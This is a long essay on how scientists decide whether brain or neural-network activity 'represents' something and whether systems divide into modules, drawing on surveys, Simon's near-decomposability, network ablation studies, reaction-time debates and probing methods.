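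The direction matters for the monkey's task, so the main question at the level of usability is whether a later stage could read it. Researchers often check this with a linear decoder, which essentially takes a weighted sum of the activity, assuming that the next brain area could do the same. Several areas might pass this test, including some that play no part in the monkey's decision.

At the level of use, an area of the visual cortex called MT represents the direction of motion, because experimenters can influence the monkey's judgement of that direction by interfering with MT. If interfering with another area does not change the judgement, that area does not represent the direction at this level, even if a decoder can read the direction from it perfectly.

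The levels also differ on what counts as a mistake. People often see faces in electrical outlets. The fusiform face area is a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Suppose an outlet produces the same activity there as a real face does. At the level of information, the activity represents "a face or something that looks like one", so there is no mistake. If we assume that the area's function is to pick out other people, then it has misrepresented the outlet.

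Baker and colleagues think the stricter levels suit different research, not that they are more correct. Each level has its own limits. If a linear decoder fails, the information may still be there in another form. A successful intervention shows that the animal uses the state, but not necessarily what the state represents. For example, biologists have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and helps the frog catch prey, but they still argue about what it represents.

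Harvey's formula belongs at the level of use, because it requires a receiver. But use can mean an effect on behaviour or an effect on another part of the system. Baker and colleagues note that showing an effect on another part requires knowledge or assumptions about how the system divides into modules, such as which states belong to perception and which to memory. They also warn that researchers can take such assumptions too far, since one group of neurons may have many functions and one function may involve many groups. So if we assumed the modules to get evidence of internal use, we cannot use that evidence to show that the system is modular.

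### What researchers mean by "represents"

It would help if scientists already shared a definition of representation. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery looked for one in the survey experiments reported in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised online. A total of 736 people completed the survey, and the analysis covers the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers among them.

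Respondents read four short stories about experiments that record brain activity while someone looks at pictures, such as faces and houses. After each story, they rated six descriptions of the activity from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three of the descriptions implied that the activity stands for something: it *represents*, *is about* or *identifies* the stimulus. Two were plainly causal, that it *responds to* or *processes* the stimulus. The sixth was that it *carries information* about the stimulus.

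In three of the stories, Favela and Machery varied a detail to see whether it mattered:

| What varied | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|
| The activity came from a single neuron or from a whole brain area | Very little |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces; for neuroscientists the difference was too small to be significant |
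| The story did or did not place the area in a larger network that used its response | None that they could detect |

Everyone got the same fourth story, in which a brain area that responds to faces responds once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the area had misrepresented the house, while philosophers were somewhat less reluctant to say that it had.

Overall, the scientists agreed that the activity responds to the stimulus, processes it and carries information about it. Their average answer on whether it represents the stimulus was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and individual answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet an overwhelming majority in each discipline answered yes to "Does cognition involve representations?"

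Favela and Machery concluded that scientists should either make the concept of representation more precise or drop it. They have since taken more seriously a third option, leaving it vague. *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025) records a discussion in which they suggest that the vagueness may help people from different fields talk to one another, as the vagueness of "gene" perhaps does in biology. Favela would still rather get rid of the word.

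The surveys may exaggerate how confused scientists are. According to Middlebrooks, the philosopher Rosa Cao thinks researchers can use the word "representation" confidently in ways the questions did not capture. In their *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery concede that stories that emphasized evolution more might have produced different answers. Some respondents may also have hedged because they knew philosophers were asking.

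The philosopher Andrew Richmond, who raised that last possibility in a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, also objects more basically that the surveys asked scientists to sort brain activity into representations and everything else, when sorting is only one use of concepts. Engineers, for example, sometimes model traffic with equations for fluid flow. Asking them whether traffic is a fluid would tell you very little about how the equations help them.

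Richmond seems right that one can use a concept well without being able to say where it applies. But the surveys show that not everyone will understand "this area represents faces" in the same way. Anyone who wants to test this claim has to say whether they mean that the area carries information about faces, that the information is in a usable form, or that the brain uses it.

### What representation-talk could be useful for

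Baker and colleagues mostly ask whether a state is useful to the animal or machine that has it, while Harvey asks whether calling the state a representation is useful to us. The answers can differ. A bicycle needs its chain, but a mechanic gains nothing by thinking of the chain as representing the rider's effort.

Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, writes that cognitive scientists explaining how a system performs a task often find it useful to suppose that something inside the system stands for something else. This could help them do at least five things, and each needs its own measure. As an example, suppose that a network of twenty units controls the robot that has to steer towards a lamp after the lamp has gone out. Someone proposes that five of the units hold the lamp's direction and that the other fifteen use it to steer.

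One benefit would be better predictions about new cases. If the proposal is right, we should be able to predict where the robot will go when the lamp appears somewhere untested. We can measure success by the average difference, in degrees, between the predicted and actual headings.

We might also predict the effects of interventions. While the robot is remembering a lamp on its right, an experimenter could give the five units the activity they normally have for a lamp thirty degrees to the left. The robot should then turn thirty degrees to the left. We would again measure the average error, but we should also test changes that we expect to make no difference, because an explanation in which every part affects every other part is not very useful.

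A third benefit is brevity. If every unit has a connection to every unit, including itself, a complete description of the network lists 400 weights, whereas the proposal might get by with a handful of numbers. But it is easy to be brief if one doesn't mind being wrong. A standard remedy in statistics is to add the cost of correcting the errors:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections that turn its predictions into the actual data

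We measure both in bits and choose the explanation with the lower total. An explanation's length has to include the list of which units belong to which part.

Engineers may care more about repairing or redesigning the system. Suppose they want the robot to approach sounds instead of lamps. If the proposal is right, they might be able to replace the light sensors with microphones, connect these to the five memory units, and leave the steering alone. We could compare them with engineers who have a different explanation by counting how many attempts each group needs or measuring how well each altered robot works.

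Some redesigns only require that information be available, whether or not the system uses it. Baker and colleagues give the example of brain–computer interfaces, which let people control devices such as robotic arms with their brain activity. Designers of these interfaces usually start by looking for activity from which a simple decoder can read the intended movement. However, research on macaques suggests that the activity patterns that work best may be largely those the brain already uses.

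Finally, an explanation might help people understand the system. Richmond's commentary refers to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who has studied what people can predict or generalise after hearing what something is for, as opposed to how it works. We could do the same here by giving people one of two explanations at random and counting how many questions about the robot they answer correctly. It would be a mistake to ask them instead whether they feel they understand it.

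An explanation can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. A large set of equations may predict the robot's every move but not help the person who has to repair it. Researchers therefore need to say which benefit they are testing for before they see the results. Otherwise, each side can pick the measure on which its own explanation did better.

### Making the comparison fair

An explanation is only useful compared with some alternative. A list of the network's 400 weights would be a weak alternative, because almost anything is easier to work with. A fair alternative for the robot would be the best dynamical explanation anyone can find, perhaps two or three equations for how the network settles into a stable state and how that state drives the wheels. The people developing each explanation should have the same data and put in the same effort.

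A rival worth adding keeps the division into five units and fifteen but does not say that anything stands for the lamp. It says only that the five units settle into various patterns and that each pattern makes the other fifteen turn the wheels in a certain way. If this rival does as well as the original proposal, the division was useful and the talk of representation added nothing.

The two explanations might lead us to expect different things if someone picks up the robot in the dark and turns it round. If the five units' pattern stands for the lamp's direction relative to the robot's body, it should shift to make up for the turn. The explanation that mentions only patterns and wheels gives us no reason to expect this, though we could add the shift to that explanation afterwards.

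The comparison should also use held-out tests, cases that nobody looked at while building the explanations. Putnam's trick with the coffee would fail such a test. At the eighth minute the coffee reaches a temperature that is on neither list, so we can't use the pairing to decide whether it counts as A or B. Putnam could extend the lists, but only after seeing the new temperature.

Held-out tests can't show that representations are unnecessary for explaining a bicycle, because the force on the chain will keep matching the force on the pedals. To show that, we need to compare the explanation that uses representations with a rival one. Ordinary mechanics predicts everything about the bicycle that representations do, and it is no harder to understand.

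We also need a control, a system that we know lacks the structure we're looking for. For the robot, this could be a network built to use all twenty units for both remembering the lamp and steering. If our method also finds five "memory units" in that network, and they score as well as the original five, then finding them in the robot isn't good evidence that it has a separate memory. We should also test the method on a network with a separate memory built in, to make sure that it can find one.

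With these precautions, we can largely answer Haselager and colleagues. They showed that we can't test for representations by asking whether a representational description *fits*, because one nearly always does. But we can still test whether that description does better than another on unseen cases.

### What success would show

Suppose that representation-talk wins such a comparison. Philosophers still disagree about what we would have learned.

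In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that a state has to do a distinctively representational job to count as a representation, even if the theory that calls it one works well. In an example that Tonneau quotes, a biologist explains a process by saying that a structure acts as a pump, but the structure only absorbs a chemical. It would be wrong to call it a pump, however well the rest of the theory works, because it acts more like a sponge. Ramsey thinks that much of what neuroscientists call representation is a similar mistake. They often mean only that a cell responds reliably to something and passes the effect on. The firing pin in a gun also does that, since it responds to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but it does not represent anything.

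Ramsey's best candidates for real representations are map-like inner models that a system uses in place of the real thing to solve a problem. Artiga (2026) explains that maps differ enough from detectors that this approach seems able to count some states as representations without counting all of them. A model must be used by the system to qualify. Ramsey points out that driftwood on an empty beach does not represent anything, even if it happens to lie in the shape of a map of the area.

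To apply Ramsey's standard, we would have to know more about the robot's five units. If one of them switches on when the lamp is to the left and drives the right wheel, it is like a firing pin. If their activity is arranged like the directions around the robot, and the robot uses that arrangement to work out how far to turn, they are more like a map. Tonneau doubts that even a map-like arrangement is enough to make them representations, because people use maps *as* maps and nobody inside the brain can do that.

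Frances Egan expects less from representations. As Richmond describes her view in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, the real theory of a brain process is mathematical and does not mention what anything stands for. Talk of representations is a "gloss" on this theory that helps scientists communicate and connects the mathematics to the ability they wanted to explain, such as recognising a face. If Egan is right, talk of representations should help people understand a system, but not yield better predictions than the complete mathematical theory. Critics say this view is unstable, because either the gloss adds so little that there are really no representations, or it is a substantial claim and we still have to explain what a representation is.

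Richmond tries to avoid that question. He argues that representational notions help scientists model a system's causal structure by letting them borrow a structure from somewhere else. If you found a computer on a beach, you would probably try treating its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations, because logic is a good guide to which pulse will follow which. Archaeologists did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device. They understood one of its parts, a pin in a slot, by supposing that it represented an irregularity in the moon's motion. In the same way, a neuroscientist who says that a brain area represents faces is using facts about faces to model what the brain does. Richmond concludes that the environment serves as a model of the brain, rather than the brain modelling the environment.

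Richmond's account fits Harvey's "experimental matter" well, because it makes success depend on whether the resulting models are accurate and helpful. It also suggests that representation-talk should help most when we want to explain an ability to deal with something outside the system, when the system is complicated, and when evolution or design has fitted it to its surroundings. It should help less when a few simple equations would be enough. For a thoroughly representational explanation, Richmond also wants the steps *between* input and output to be about things in the world, for instance edges, then shapes, then objects, then faces.

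The drawback is that a successful model does not show that the brain represents anything in Ramsey's sense. My hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation, would be an excellent model of yours, but nobody thinks that yours represents mine. Richmond accepts this because he is explaining what representational notions do for scientists, not what representations are.

He thinks philosophers should argue the way neuroscientists argue about the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. Some neuroscientists model it as a set of neurons tuned to features of the body and its surroundings. Others model it as a dynamical system that produces commands as its state changes over time. They can compare the two models without first agreeing on what a representation is. But those who favour the first, representational model have to say which neurons have which function, and they can do that only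 if the motor cortex has parts with stable functions.

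## Finding parts and testing whether they work separately

An explanation in terms of senders and receivers needs parts that work fairly independently. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence, gave the best-known account of such parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible.

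### Heat in four rooms

Simon's example is a building that no heat can enter or leave. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at many different temperatures, those within each room will have nearly the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at almost one temperature.

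Four rooms are enough to show the mathematics. Thin walls join A₁ to A₂ and B₁ to B₂, thick walls join A₁ to B₁ and A₂ to B₂, and no other rooms touch. A wall's conductance is how fast heat flows through it for each degree of difference between its two sides. Let this be 1 for the thin walls and 0.01 for the thick ones. If the letters also stand for the rooms' temperatures, and *t* is in hours, then

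dA₁/d*t* = (A₂ − A₁) + 0.01(B₁ − A₁)

and the other three rooms have matching equations.

Adding and subtracting these equations gives the rate at which each kind of difference fades. Differences within the pairs fade at a rate of about 2 (exactly 2 or 2.02, depending on whether the two pairs differ in the same direction), so they halve about every 21 minutes. The difference between the pairs' average temperatures fades at a rate of only 0.02, so it takes about 35 hours to halve. Suppose the A rooms start at 30 and 20 degrees and the B rooms at 12 and 8. Three hours later, both A rooms are at about 24.6 degrees and both B rooms at about 10.4, so from then on we need only one thermometer in each pair.

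This building therefore divides well into two parts. In the short run, each pair behaves almost independently of the other, and in the long run it responds only to the other's average temperature, which is the kind of limited signal a module is supposed to receive.

If we replace the thick walls with thin ones, so that every conductance is 1, the rates become 2, 2 and 4. The difference between the A rooms and the B rooms now fades as fast as some of the differences within each pair, so one thermometer per pair is never enough. We could also pair A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂, and the equations would look exactly the same. Harvey's claim that many divisions are equally good is true of these two divisions.

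Most systems lie in between. If the walls between the pairs have conductance *c*, the difference between the pairs fades at rate 2*c*, and differences within them fade at rates 2 and 2 + 2*c*. At *c* = 0.5, the differences within the pairs fade only two or three times as fast as the difference between them, and whether to call the pairs parts is a matter of taste.

In this example, a weak connection always has a weak effect, but in a neural network it can have a strong one. If a group of units has two attractors, a faint signal at the right moment can determine which one it settles into. So we can't always judge how much one part affects another from the strength of the connections between them.

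### Why expect parts at all?

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny minority of all conceivable systems but common in nature. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of a thousand parts. Each time they add a part, there is a one in a hundred chance that an interruption makes the unfinished piece fall apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go and finishes 44 of every million attempts. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and combines ten of those into a watch. Nine out of ten of his attempts at each unit succeed. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long to make a watch. He inferred that complex things evolve much faster from stable intermediate forms, and so tend to be made of them.

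That argument is a weaker reason to expect parts in trained networks than in animals. Training changes all the weights slightly at every step, and a half-trained network keeps its weights if someone pauses the training. Even in animals, the argument is mainly about pieces that can survive by themselves while something larger forms. It does not show whether each piece will have its own job afterwards.

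Simon also considered that systems without such parts may be common too, but that we fail to notice or understand them because we would have to keep track of too many interactions. He did not try to settle how much of the apparent order comes from the world and how much from our limitations, though he thought evolution accounted for at least half of it.

### A strategy that can fail

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treat decomposition as a research strategy that may or may not work on a given system. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen describe the steps in *Understanding non-modular functionality*. Researchers pick out something the system does and guess at simpler operations that would together produce it. They also divide the system physically into components, then try to match the operations to the components.

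Researchers might guess that the robot that steers towards a lamp after the lamp has gone out stores a direction and then computes how far to turn. If no group of units does either job, they may have guessed the wrong operations or grouped the units badly. They may also have misdescribed what the robot does. For example, it might just keep turning at the speed it had when the light went out, so there would be no stored direction to find.

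Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen argue that the strategy fails completely for some systems, and that we cannot understand those systems at all. On their view, understanding something means being able to answer questions about what would happen if it were different. Nobody can answer such questions about a system if every small change has untraceable effects throughout it.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen illustrate the difficulty with Robby, a simulated robot devised by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, which collects soda cans on a ten-by-ten grid. Robby can sense only its own square and the four next to it. Each of these may be empty, contain a can or be a wall, so a list of 243 moves covers every situation. They evolved such lists with a genetic algorithm, and the best scored 480 points, compared with 420 for a sensible program written by a person.

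The most successful Robbys sometimes stand on a can without picking it up. They leave it as a marker, collect the cans beside it, and then come back for it. This is only worthwhile if Robby behaves suitably in the squares nearby. So although Robby's program divides perfectly into 243 entries, and we know exactly what each one does, we cannot tell whether changing one would improve the score without considering many of the others.

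The marker strategy explains an otherwise baffling habit, though Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen are right that it does not explain Robby's whole performance. Understanding seems to come in degrees, as near-decomposability does, so an incomplete decomposition can still be useful.

### Searching a network for parts

The most direct way to look for parts in a neural network is to group units that are strongly connected to one another. Spectral clustering, a common method, treats the network much like the building. It calculates which pattern of temperature differences would fade most slowly if heat flowed along the connections, and divides the units accordingly. With thick walls, the slowest-fading pattern in the four rooms separates the A rooms from the B rooms. With equal walls, two patterns tie for slowest, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

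By 2020, Watanabe and, separately, Filan and colleagues had found some modular structure in ordinary trained networks by clustering their units. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) objected that it was unclear whether each cluster had its own function. Two computations can also pass through the same unit but use different weights, in which case the unit does little more than carry signals for both. Csordás and colleagues therefore searched for groups of weights.

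Their method starts with a trained network whose weights no longer change. They then train a mask that determines whether to keep or delete each weight. At first, every weight has a high chance of being kept. The training procedure favours masks that let the network perform one chosen subtask and penalises keeping weights, so the final mask keeps roughly the weights that the subtask needs.

A successful mask does not show that the network already had a separate part for the subtask, because choosing which weights to delete is a way of training a network and might create an ability that no part had before. Csordás and colleagues therefore also reversed the masks, deleting the weights that the subtask needed and keeping the rest.

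This allows a test that neuropsychologists have long used on people with brain damage. If an injury makes it hard to recognise faces but not other objects, the brain may have a part for recognising faces, or faces may just be harder to recognise, so that any damage affects this ability first. Difficulty alone cannot explain why another injury has the opposite effect. In 1997, Moscovitch and colleagues described a person with this opposite pattern, who could recognise faces normally but not objects. In a double dissociation like this, damage to one part harms task A and spares task B, while damage to another part does the reverse.

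Csordás and colleagues found largely separate weights for each sum in a feedforward network that had to add two pairs of numbers. When they deleted the weights for the first sum, accuracy on it fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second sum stayed at 94%. Deleting the weights for the second sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 21% and left accuracy on the first at 92%.

These parts are quite separate, but an engineer would not have designed them this way, because both sums are the same operation and one adder could have done both. The network learned to add twice. In another experiment, addition and multiplication used the same input and output units, and the network shared more weights near its inputs and outputs than in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operations were alike.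 Networks that learned to follow simple text commands also developed special weights for some combinations of commands, even though the same rules applied to all of them. So a network can have separate parts that do not match the operations we would list.

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) applied similar masks to tasks that combine two simpler judgements. In one task, a network is given four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network must pick out the fourth. A network might judge "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it might compare each image with a stored template for the combination.

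To find out, the researchers looked for a set of weights that could judge "inside" but not "touching", and then deleted it from the full network. The deletion should harm both judgements about equally if the network uses templates, but mostly harm "inside" if it makes the judgements separately. They ran similar tests on several image networks and on a small language model that checked grammatical agreement. Many of the networks had fairly separate parts for the two judgements, though most did not divide the task perfectly. Training language models on general text beforehand made the separation more consistent.

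Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off units, makes networks better at withstanding the deletion of weights, so Lepori and colleagues trained their networks without it. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it points to a weakness of damage tests. If a network has a spare copy of a part, deleting one copy may not noticeably hurt performance, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the part had no function.

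### Parts that cut across units

Masks still assign each weight to a part or leave it out. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look instead for parts that consist of combinations of activations. Suppose that two units have activations

*u*₁ = *x* + *y*  and  *u*₂ = *x* − *y*

and that the network needs *x* only for task A and *y* only for task B. Damage to either unit will harm both tasks. But *u*₁ + *u*₂ depends only on *x*, and *u*₁ − *u*₂ depends only on *y*. If we treat the sum and the difference as the parts, the network divides perfectly.

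For a network with many units, Saha and colleagues write the activations as a list of numbers **h** and multiply it by a matrix *Q* to get a new list, **z** = *Q***h**. They divide **z** into a block for task A, a block for task B, and a residual block for everything else. They allow *Q* to be one of three kinds of transformation:

- A permutation only changes the order of the units, so each block is simply a group of units.
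- An orthogonal transformation, or rotation, can mix units but keeps the new axes at right angles. Apart from a change of scale, taking the sum and difference of two units is an example.
- An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the axes, within limits. It would be necessary if the activations were *u*₁ = *x* + *y* and *u*₂ = *y*, because recovering *x* takes *u*₁ − *u*₂, and that direction is not at right angles to *u*₂.

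Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is an invertible linear map. Researchers can therefore ask how general a transformation they need to separate two tasks.

In networks trained on explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues adjust *Q* until a simple readout of each block gives the right answers for its task. Then they run the network on new trials. At every time step they compute **z**, set one block to zero, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue. They measure the damage with a double dissociation index:

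DDI = max(min(*S*₁, *S*₂) − max(*C*₁, *C*₂), 0)

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the intended drops in accuracy, each on the task whose block the experimenters removed. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the collateral drops, each on the task they meant to spare. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger collateral drop, or zero if that difference is negative.

For example, they trained networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The intact networks were right about 87.2% of the time on both tasks. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour, and removing the colour block reduced it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index calculated from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. The scale runs to 1, but a network that guesses between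 two answers is right half the time, so even a perfect division would give an index of only about 0.37.

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units to do eleven tasks at once, using a set-up that Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose values are never negative and have no upper limit, while others used tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

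In the softplus networks, 74% of the units were specialised, meaning that their activity varied more than three times as much during one of the two tasks as during the other. In the tanh networks, only 30% were. Yang and colleagues had seen a similar contrast and concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure. The damage tests tell a different story:

| How the researchers divided the activity | Softplus | Tanh |
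|---|---|---|
| By the specialisation of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Even with a permutation trained to find a better grouping of the tanh units, the index reached only 0.08. Random answers to these tasks would be right about one time in five, which limits the index to about 0.8. Compared with that limit, the softplus networks divide almost as well as they could, and the tanh networks divide partially, but only if the parts don't have to be made of whole units.

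### What the tests on vision and language models measured

Saha and colleagues also divided the activity of large image and language models, but tested the divisions differently. For images, they wanted one block for content (what a picture shows) and one for style. They redrew each photograph in many artistic styles to get pairs of pictures with the same content but different styles, and pairs with the same style but different content. They trained *Q* to place the first kind of pair close together in the content block and the second kind close together in the style block.

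They tested the blocks by retrieval. For each of 10,000 new pictures, they found the pictures with the most similar activity in each block and checked what those pictures had in common with the new one. In an image model called Swin-Base, a permutation barely helped. A picture's nearest neighbours in the style block were only 1.1 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with an invertible linear map. Most other image models showed a similar pattern, but style retrieval was weak in the ResNet family with every transformation. In language models, they separated grammatical structure from meaning with similar success.

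The paper's abstract says that content and style, and syntax and meaning, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but retrieval removes nothing. Retrieval shows that the information is usable, not that the model uses it. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content block next, to see whether the model gets worse at recognising objects but not at judging textures.

In their own motion and colour networks, they found a single direction of activity that accounted for 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion signal. Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not depend on it, even though it contained a lot of information about the motion.

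### Did the researchers find the division or make it?

Harvey could say that these results prove his point, because the procedure was set up to find modules. The observers chose the two tasks, the sizes of the blocks and the permitted transformations, and then had a computer search for a division that suited them. During the search, they saved whichever version of *Q* did best on a rough measure of dissociation.

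But Saha and colleagues' search sometimes failed to find separate parts. They compared each of the maps for motion and colour with 100 random maps that stretched the activity just as much but in different directions. The index averaged 0.26 across ten networks for the trained maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. When they shuffled the correct answers before training the maps, it averaged 0.01. The method also failed to separate tasks that seem to need the same computation. For instance, they tried to separate choosing the stronger of two stimuli from making the same choice with a delay between the stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index reached only 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks.

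So the observer chooses what to ask, but the answer depends largely on the network. This refutes the idea that all divisions of a network are equally good, though it does little to weaken Harvey's demand that people say which division they are using. Some independent evidence also supports the divisions of the image models. The style block was better at predicting activity in early visual areas of people's brains, and the content block was better for later areas that help with recognising objects.

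The comparison does not fully answer Harvey, because a random map is a weak baseline. A stronger test would compare against a quite different division that had been optimised just as carefully. If several such divisions did equally well, the choice between them would again be up to the observer. Content and style separated well for a wide range of block sizes, so the result does not depend on one particular size, but it also does not fix exactly where a block ends. Removing the residual block from the motion and colour networks reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so each task also depends on activity outside its own block.

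A bigger gap is that Harvey's formula requires Q and S to be a sender and a receiver, and a double dissociation can show that a system has separate parts without showing that any of them communicate. The two parts in the adding network work side by side, and neither needs information from the other. The same may be true of two blocks that a network uses for different tasks on different trials. Lepori and colleagues' experiments come closer to showing communication, because the network has to combine the results of its two judgements to give an answer.

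### Modules that nobody has found yet

For seven years, the tanh networks were a good example of networks without modules. Then researchers looked for parts that cut across units, and found some. Saul Sternberg, a psychologist who has worked on dividing mental processes since the 1960s, has pointed out that modules can always turn up later in a system that seemed to have none. On his criterion, two processes are separate modules if we can change each of them without changing the other. If our data are precise enough, we can demonstrate modularity by finding such changes, but failing to find them doesn't demonstrate that the system isn't modular, because we may have tried the wrong changes or measured the wrong thing. Repeated failure should still make us more and more doubtful that a proposed division is right.

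This makes it hard to confirm that a brain is non-modular, a possibility Harvey raises. Even if neuroscientists searched for a century without finding good parts, someone could still suggest a division they had not tried. When we know a system's equations, we can sometimes prove a negative result, such as that the four rooms with equal walls have no best division into pairs. For larger networks, it is more realistic to rule out one kind of division at a time, for example by showing that no grouping of single units works.

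To show that two processes are modular, we need evidence that a change to one left the other unchanged. Failing to detect an effect is not enough, because a small experiment will miss many real effects, and a measurement may stay the same while the process behind it changes.

### Reaction times and the Stroop task

Psychologists often cannot damage or even observe the parts they study, so they infer them from how long people take to respond. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word and name the colour of its ink. They are slower if the word names a different colour, and also if the ink is pale. Suppose pale ink adds 60 milliseconds and a conflicting word adds 100. If the two together add 160, the effects are additive. One explanation is that people first identify the colour and then retrieve its name. Pale ink lengthens the first stage, a conflicting word lengthens the second, and the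 total time is the sum of the two stages.

Tom Stafford and colleagues found additive effects in an experiment with twenty people, five strengths of colour and three kinds of word. Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, then argued that a single-stage model could explain the result equally well. Stafford (2012), in *It isn't simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour*, describes how they built versions of a well-known network model of the task with and without separate stages. Both kinds could produce either additive or non-additive effects without any change to their architecture. Stafford calls it a logical fallacy to infer separate stages from additive effects, because something other than separate stages might also cause them.

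Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, agrees that additive effects do not *imply* separate stages, and claims only that they support the idea, as a successful prediction supports any theory. But he denies that the single-stage simulation produced additive effects. If it had, a conflicting word would have caused the same delay, compared with a neutral word, at every strength of colour. The simulated delays, from the palest colour to the strongest, were 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in arbitrary units. Stafford and Gurney also did not fit their models to the experimental data.

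Sternberg thinks the single-stage model is implausible anyway, because it implies that pale ink slows people in reading the word as much as in identifying the colour. Reading speed probably depends mainly on the word's brightness against its background, which the experiment kept constant. He accepts that several other models without strict stages produce additive effects, but in all the ones that he knew of, the two factors affect different processes. If so, additive effects are still evidence for separate processes, although the processes may overlap in time.

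Sternberg's figures are a serious problem for the claim that the two kinds of system give the same pattern of reaction times, because a delay that varies by more than three-quarters is not constant. Stafford's logical point still holds, but how much it matters in practice depends on how easily a single process could match the human data, and this simulation does not show that it would be easy. The best next step would be to fit both models to the same people's reaction times and compare their predictions for new conditions.

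### Damaging a microprocessor

We can check whether a method for finding parts gives the right answer by testing it on a machine that people designed, because we already know the machine's parts, which we don't for a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

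They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 were necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist who found neurons like these might be tempted to conclude that one of them was specialized for *Donkey Kong*. If removing one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and removing another stops only *Space Invaders*, the two form a double dissociation.

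But the chip has no part specifically for *Donkey Kong*. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, which any program can use. A transistor may be necessary for only one of three games because only that game uses a particular operation while starting up. Jonas and Kording expect that the apparent specialisation would not carry over to other games, which a held-out test with new games should show.

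The chip is modular. It has registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that interprets instructions, and engineers explain it very successfully in terms of these parts. The damage test missed them because every game uses most of the chip, so comparing games does not isolate any one module. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. Bechtel and Richardson's strategy allows for this kind of failure, in which the parts are real but the researchers have started from the wrong description of what the system does.

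Removing larger pieces might also help. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip could reveal a rough division of labour, but they would not count that as understanding how the system works. We would also need to know what input each piece receives from the others and what it does with that input.

They also tried to trace this traffic with a method that tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the later activity of another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects the results of its arithmetic. But for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, which made a two-way exchange look one-way.

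## Testing whether one part represents something to another

Once we have found a system's parts, we can use them to fill in Harvey's formula. Suppose damage tests have confirmed that, in the robot that steers towards a vanished lamp, five units keep a memory and the other fifteen steer. Then Q is the group of five, P is the pattern of activity that passes from them to the rest, R is the direction of the lamp, and S is the group of fifteen. We can test this description because it implies that P varies with the lamp's direction, that the steering units depend on P for that direction, and that some of the robot's mistakes come from P indicating the wrong direction.

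*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these claims into three criteria (information, use and misrepresentation) and gives a test for each. Harding wrote the criteria for language models, but they apply to any system we can divide into an upstream part, a downstream part and a list of activations between them. The researcher chooses this division before testing, so the tests cannot show that it is a good one.

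### Reading the signal

The test for information uses a probe, a simple decoder that learns to read some fact off a system's internal activity. We record P on many runs, note where the lamp was each time, train the probe on some of the runs and test it on the others. The quantity we want to know is the mutual information between R and P:

*I*(R; P) = *H*(R) − *H*(R | P)

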